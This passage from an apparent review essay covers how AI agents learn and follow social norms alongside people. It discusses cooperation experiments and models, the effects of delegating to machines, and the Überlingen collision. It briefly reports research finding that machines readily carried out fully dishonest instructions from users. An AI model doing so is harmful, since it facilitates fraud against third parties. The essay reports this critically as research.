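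- **Resolve conflicts.** If every available action breaks some norm, the agent should choose the one that breaks the weaker norms.
- **Find the relevant norms quickly.** Checking every possible action against every norm would take too long, so the agent has to organise its norms by context.

Watching people is not enough for an agent to learn norms. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. A learner can tell the difference because people would rather not wait, and because they scold anyone who pushes in. Prohibitions are harder to observe, since people who obey them usually do nothing visible. An agent in a classroom might also wrongly conclude that the teacher keeps breaking norms that apply only to students. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend building in a starting set of norms, which the agent can extend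 through instruction, observation, people's disapproval and its own questions.

Some of these obstacles have shrunk since 2019. Malle and colleagues wrote that no algorithm could yet use the evidence of what people give up by complying. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents now do something close to this by inferring a rule when others act against their own interest. Language models also come with considerable knowledge of contexts. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) recall an old AI safety problem in which a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected to have to write such common sense into a reward. A language model can already identify which object probably has an owner, and a user can tell it to act as a human janitor would.

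### Appropriate conduct without a single principle

Leibo and colleagues doubt that machines should look for one principle behind all norms. The same person would find some conduct right for a comedy-writing assistant but wrong for a teaching assistant. They also reject the idea that a society has a deep shared objective and that its disagreements are misunderstandings. In their view, societies whose members want different things hold together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

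Among strangers, this sense comes from norms, which Leibo and colleagues define by widespread, conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Among friends, it depends on their history, as when they take turns paying for dinner. Some norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, have no agreed wording. An engineer can't write such a norm into a specification like the one for the corridor, so the machine has to learn it from examples and reactions.

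The theory explains how a machine can cooperate with people who would never agree on a standard of fairness. It is less helpful when a community's habits are bad. Leibo and colleagues accept that a sense of appropriateness can also stabilise bad behaviour. In a hospital where everyone expects cleaners to stand aside for doctors, even when the cleaner's errand is urgent, a robot that learned the local norm would make cleaners wait too. The designer has to decide whether the robot should copy that norm, and can't rely on local approval to decide, because the designer is questioning whether people there are right to approve of it.

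### A pedestrian, a vehicle and three principles

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract unwritten norms from behaviour. In their computer game, one player controls a pedestrian and another a vehicle, on paths that cross. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 are gone. The first to cross gains 50. A collision wipes out both scores and takes 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. Ninety-six anonymously paired people played 3,456 games with one another, each lasting about six seconds.

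The researchers sorted the games by the pair's total score and compared the successful ones with the rest. They found three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured the remaining uncertainty with a neural network that predicts the outcome from the last second of play.
- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's regard for the other's progress as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°. A much lower sum means that both are pushing ahead, and a much higher one that both are holding back.
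- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first. From an equal start, the vehicle goes first more often.

Yang and colleagues put these principles into a language model's prompt. At each decision, they gave the model the measurements and advice on using them, for example to act decisively if the uncertainty had lasted too long, or to slow down if both players were still pushing ahead late in the game. They still told the model to maximise its own score, so the principles were advice on how to coordinate, and self-interest remained the stated reason for following them.

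Language models respond too slowly to play a six-second game, so the researchers first tested five of them on 6,924 moments from the recorded games, replaying the human opponent's movements. They then trained small, fast networks to reproduce the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four prompts. Twenty-four new participants played against these networks in real time.

| Compared with | How much higher the pair's total score was with the three principles |
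|---|---|
| The same model with only a description of the game | Nearly four times as high |
| A prompt to predict the opponent's intention first | 51% |
| Pairs of humans in the first experiment | 43% |
| A prompt to fear collisions more than losing priority | 12% |

The machine's score was about 2.5 times the baseline's. Its human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any of the other three versions, so the machine did not gain at their expense.

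The fourfold gain sounds larger than it is, because a pair loses 250 points when it collides. If pairs that avoid a collision average 130 points, a pair that collides in a quarter of its games averages only 35, and preventing those collisions would raise its score almost fourfold. Most of the improvement did come from the prompt to fear collisions. The 43% advantage over human pairs is more impressive, though it compares 24 people with a different group of 96. The participants also thought they were playing other people, so the experiment could not show how they would treat a partner they knew was a machine.

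Other tests help show where the norms should come from. When the machines played each other, networks that imitated human play scored lower than the network with the principles. Imitating only the best human games was worse than imitating a wider range, apparently because the best games had no examples of recovering from a bad start. A network playing a copy of itself scored higher if it had learned advantage awareness. Like the two robots in the corridor, two identical agents need some difference between their positions to decide which goes first.

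In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained agents by trial and error. One agent was rewarded only for its own result, while the other was also rewarded for low uncertainty, complementary attitudes and the pair's joint welfare. In a tournament of ten machine strategies, the first agent scored fairly well, but its partners scored much lower. The second had both the highest individual score and the highest joint total. This is good evidence that, in this game, an agent can score higher when its reward covers more than its own result. The outcome might differ in a game where exploitation carries no risk of a collision.

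### People who exploit cooperative machines

People who notice that a machine gives way to them may exploit it. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected machines to cooperate about as much as humans would, but were more willing to exploit machines than humans. Mistrust can't explain this, because these people expected cooperation and took advantage of it, rather than defecting to protect themselves from being cheated.

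*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes other experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with humans. It also cites a review of more than 160 studies with computer players, which found that people treat these players more selfishly and may learn to exploit them. Han and colleagues warn that exploitation may become normal if rules oblige machines to cooperate with every user. But they report that a few machines with a fixed cooperative strategy stabilised cooperation among people in repeated dilemmas.

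Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, model two kinds of helpful machine in a population of people who play single Prisoner's Dilemmas. A Samaritan machine always cooperates. A discriminating machine cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. From time to time, a person compares her payoff with another member's and may copy that member's behaviour. If the other earned *g* more than she did, she copies with probability

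1/(1 + e^(−*βg*)).

When *β* is 0, she copies at random. The larger it is, the more her choice depends on payoffs.

In the file exchange, Samaritans send genuine files to both honest people and cheats, so cheating still earns a person 1 more than honesty. Samaritans influence people only by example, and a person who pays little attention to payoffs may copy a Samaritan that earned less than she did. People do not copy discriminating machines in this model, but these machines change the payoffs, since an honest person gets 2 from them and a cheat gets 1. If machines make up a share *m* of the population, honest people earn more than cheats when *m* is above 1/2. In general, *m* must exceed the sender's loss divided by the receiver's gain.

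For a very large population, Booker and colleagues' equations imply that the share of people who cooperate with Samaritans around settles at

*m*/((1 − *m*)(e^*β* − 1)),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than 1. The next table applies this to the file exchange, assuming that some people are honest at the start.

| Machines in the population | Attention to payoffs (*β*) | People who cooperate, with Samaritans | With discriminating machines |
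|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | All | None |
| 10% | 1 | 6% | None |
| 60% | 0.1 | All | All |
| 60% | 1 | 87% | All |
| 60% | 3 | 8% | All |

Booker and colleagues reach the same general conclusion. Samaritans sustain more cooperation in societies that change slowly, where payoffs have little influence on whom people copy, while discriminating machines sustain more where that influence is strong. The value of helping also matters. If a genuine file were worth 12 to the receiver instead of 2, discriminating machines would need to make up only a twelfth of the population.

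The case for Samaritans depends on people copying machines, because if they never do, cheating spreads however many Samaritans there are. Karpus and colleagues' result makes such copying doubtful, and Han and colleagues cite another model in which people cooperate less once the machines seem cooperative enough. The owner also gets a payoff of 0 whenever a Samaritan meets a cheat, which is below the participation floor. A public body might accept that, but a private owner probably wouldn't. Discriminating machines protect their owners, but they have to identify who cooperates. The main analysis assumes that they always can, whereas a real machine would sometimes refuse to help a cooperative person.

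### How moral AI can erode the demand for itself

In that model, the machines are separate members of the population, whereas Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who choose a machine to act for them. An unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, and everyone can see who uses one. Some people are selfish, and the others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation beyond its material payoff but don't want to be the only one to cooperate. Nobody can see which type another person is.

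Take the file exchange, and suppose that conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population and value mutual honesty at an extra 2. The mechanism then has five steps:

1. Before moral AI exists, everyone cheats. A conditional cooperator is honest only if her partner is at least 50% likely to be honest, and too few people are of her type. Everyone gets 1, so neither type does better than the other.
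2. When moral AI becomes available, half of the conditional cooperators adopt it. The other half see that its users are bound to be honest, and are honest with them in return. Moral AI has produced cooperation where there was none.
3. Selfish people can see the same commitment, and they cheat the users of moral AI. They now average 1.4, while conditional cooperators average a material payoff of 1.
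4. In the long run, the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls.
5. A user of moral AI then meets more cheats and fewer people who return her honesty. Fewer conditional cooperators adopt it, and once their share is down to 25%, none do.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
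|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the end everyone cheats again, as they did at the beginning, but the technology has reduced the share of conditional cooperators from 40% of the population to 25%. Their goodwill had created the demand for the technology.

With small imperfections, the share of conditional cooperators still declines but stops at a different level. If people can identify a partner's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful and its users disappear earlier, when conditional cooperators are still 31% of the population. If users can escape the constraint 10% of the time, moral AI becomes slightly more attractive, and the share of conditional cooperators continues to fall to just under 24%.

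Letting people refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses can make a larger difference. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Everyone then gets 2, and neither type has an advantage over the other. Ao and Wu show that other equilibria remain in which selfish people do better, so the right to refuse makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

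The model is a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast, since Ao and Wu have no data on how fast human preferences respond to material success, and upbringing or law could easily outweigh that effect. The third step also depends on a machine that cooperates with everyone. Cheats could not exploit a machine that cooperated only with partners under the same commitment, just as they could not exploit the conditional cooperators among Danielson's robots. The result therefore counts against unconditional cooperation more than against moral constraints in general.

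### What people ask machines to do for them

Delegation can also change how people behave without changing their preferences. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch found that people who programmed a machine in advance acted more cooperatively than people who made each decision themselves. Han and colleagues describe a similar effect in a game where a group must reach a joint target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed an agent beforehand. However, the members' gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather have played the game themselves.

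According to Ao and Wu's summary of the experiments, Nils Köbis and colleagues found in 2025 that people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

Both findings can be true because they concern different features of delegation. A person who programs an agent in advance has to choose her responses before anyone has provoked her, so she considers the exchange as a whole and can't retaliate in anger. If she states only a goal, she doesn't have to spell out how the agent should reach it. Suppose an agent files her travel expenses. To cheat with an explicit rule, she would have to write "claim 60 kilometres when I drove 40". If she writes "get me the largest refund you can", she can leave the false claim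 to the agent and avoid thinking about it.

The same person might therefore program a fair opening offer for a negotiation but give her expenses agent a vague goal that encourages fraud. The tasks also differ, since the partner who may lose out in a bargaining game is visible, while the victim of a false report is often remote. A sensible design would still have users decide in advance, but in specific terms. The agent could show its user what it plans to do in typical cases and ask for her approval, and it could refuse to lie even if she approved it. None of these experiments tested that combination.

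### When a person and a machine give opposite orders

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

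The TCAS units had coordinated correctly with each other, and the controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from combining the two, because the controller could not see what the units had advised and the crews did not share a clear rule about which source to obey. Comparing the strength of the two norms would not have helped, because pilots regard both "obey the controller" and "follow the collision warning" as close to absolute.

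International aviation rules now require a crew to follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. TCAS takes precedence because, unlike the controller, it has coordinated with the other aircraft, so the rule doesn't justify ranking machines above people in general. The rule applies for a few seconds, after which the controller regains authority.

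This is a shared norm of the kind that Chopra and Singh recommend, with duties for the pilots and the controller as well as a function for the machine. A hospital whose robots take orders from both staff and a scheduling program needs a similar rule. The rule must specify which order takes priority, in which situations and for how long, and how the person who has lost authority finds out.

### What changes when some members have moral claims

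A designer can rewrite a robot's objective so that the robot ends up above its participation floor, but nobody may change the nurse's interests that way. The norm has to respect her interests as they are, so the floor matters more in a mixed group than among machines alone.

A norm isn't fully justified just because it leaves each person at least as well off as they would be without it, since someone else may have made that alternative bad. A pedestrian whose streets fill with delivery robots may benefit from a rule for sharing the pavement, but that doesn't justify filling the pavement with robots in the first place.

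Self-interest and wider principles can lead to very different norms, as in Yang and colleagues' game between a vehicle and a pedestrian. In their prompt, they advise the vehicle to be more assertive and the pedestrian to yield, because a collision would harm the pedestrian more. That would be a reasonable tie-breaker between two delivery robots, but here it makes a person wait for a car because she is easier to hurt. Universalization leads to a different rule if it means choosing one that people would accept without knowing whether they would be walking or riding. They would probably still want pedestrians to stay out of the way of a car that cannot stop, but they would also want cars to approach slowly enough to stop, since a few lost seconds matter less than an injury.

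Some arguments for wider principles need changing too. Hofstadter's superrationality relies on the players reasoning alike, and we can't assume that a person and a program do. Group welfare needs a rule about who counts. If every agent's payoff enters the sum, a company can increase its weight by sending a hundred agents instead of one. It makes more sense to count once each person whom the agents serve or affect, unless there is reason to think the machines have moral claims of their own.

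The experiments on exploitation show that self-interest is still needed to predict whether people will keep a norm. But enforcement needs more care when people are involved. Machines can threaten one another with permanent retaliation, and only their principals bear the loss. If a care robot stopped calling for help because a patient had lied to it, the patient could die. Conditional cooperation suits file exchange, but machines must keep some duties to people whatever those people have done. Unlike a misbehaving program, a person is also entitled to an explanation and a way to correct a mistake if a machine refuses to deal with her, and the machine's owner has to provide both.
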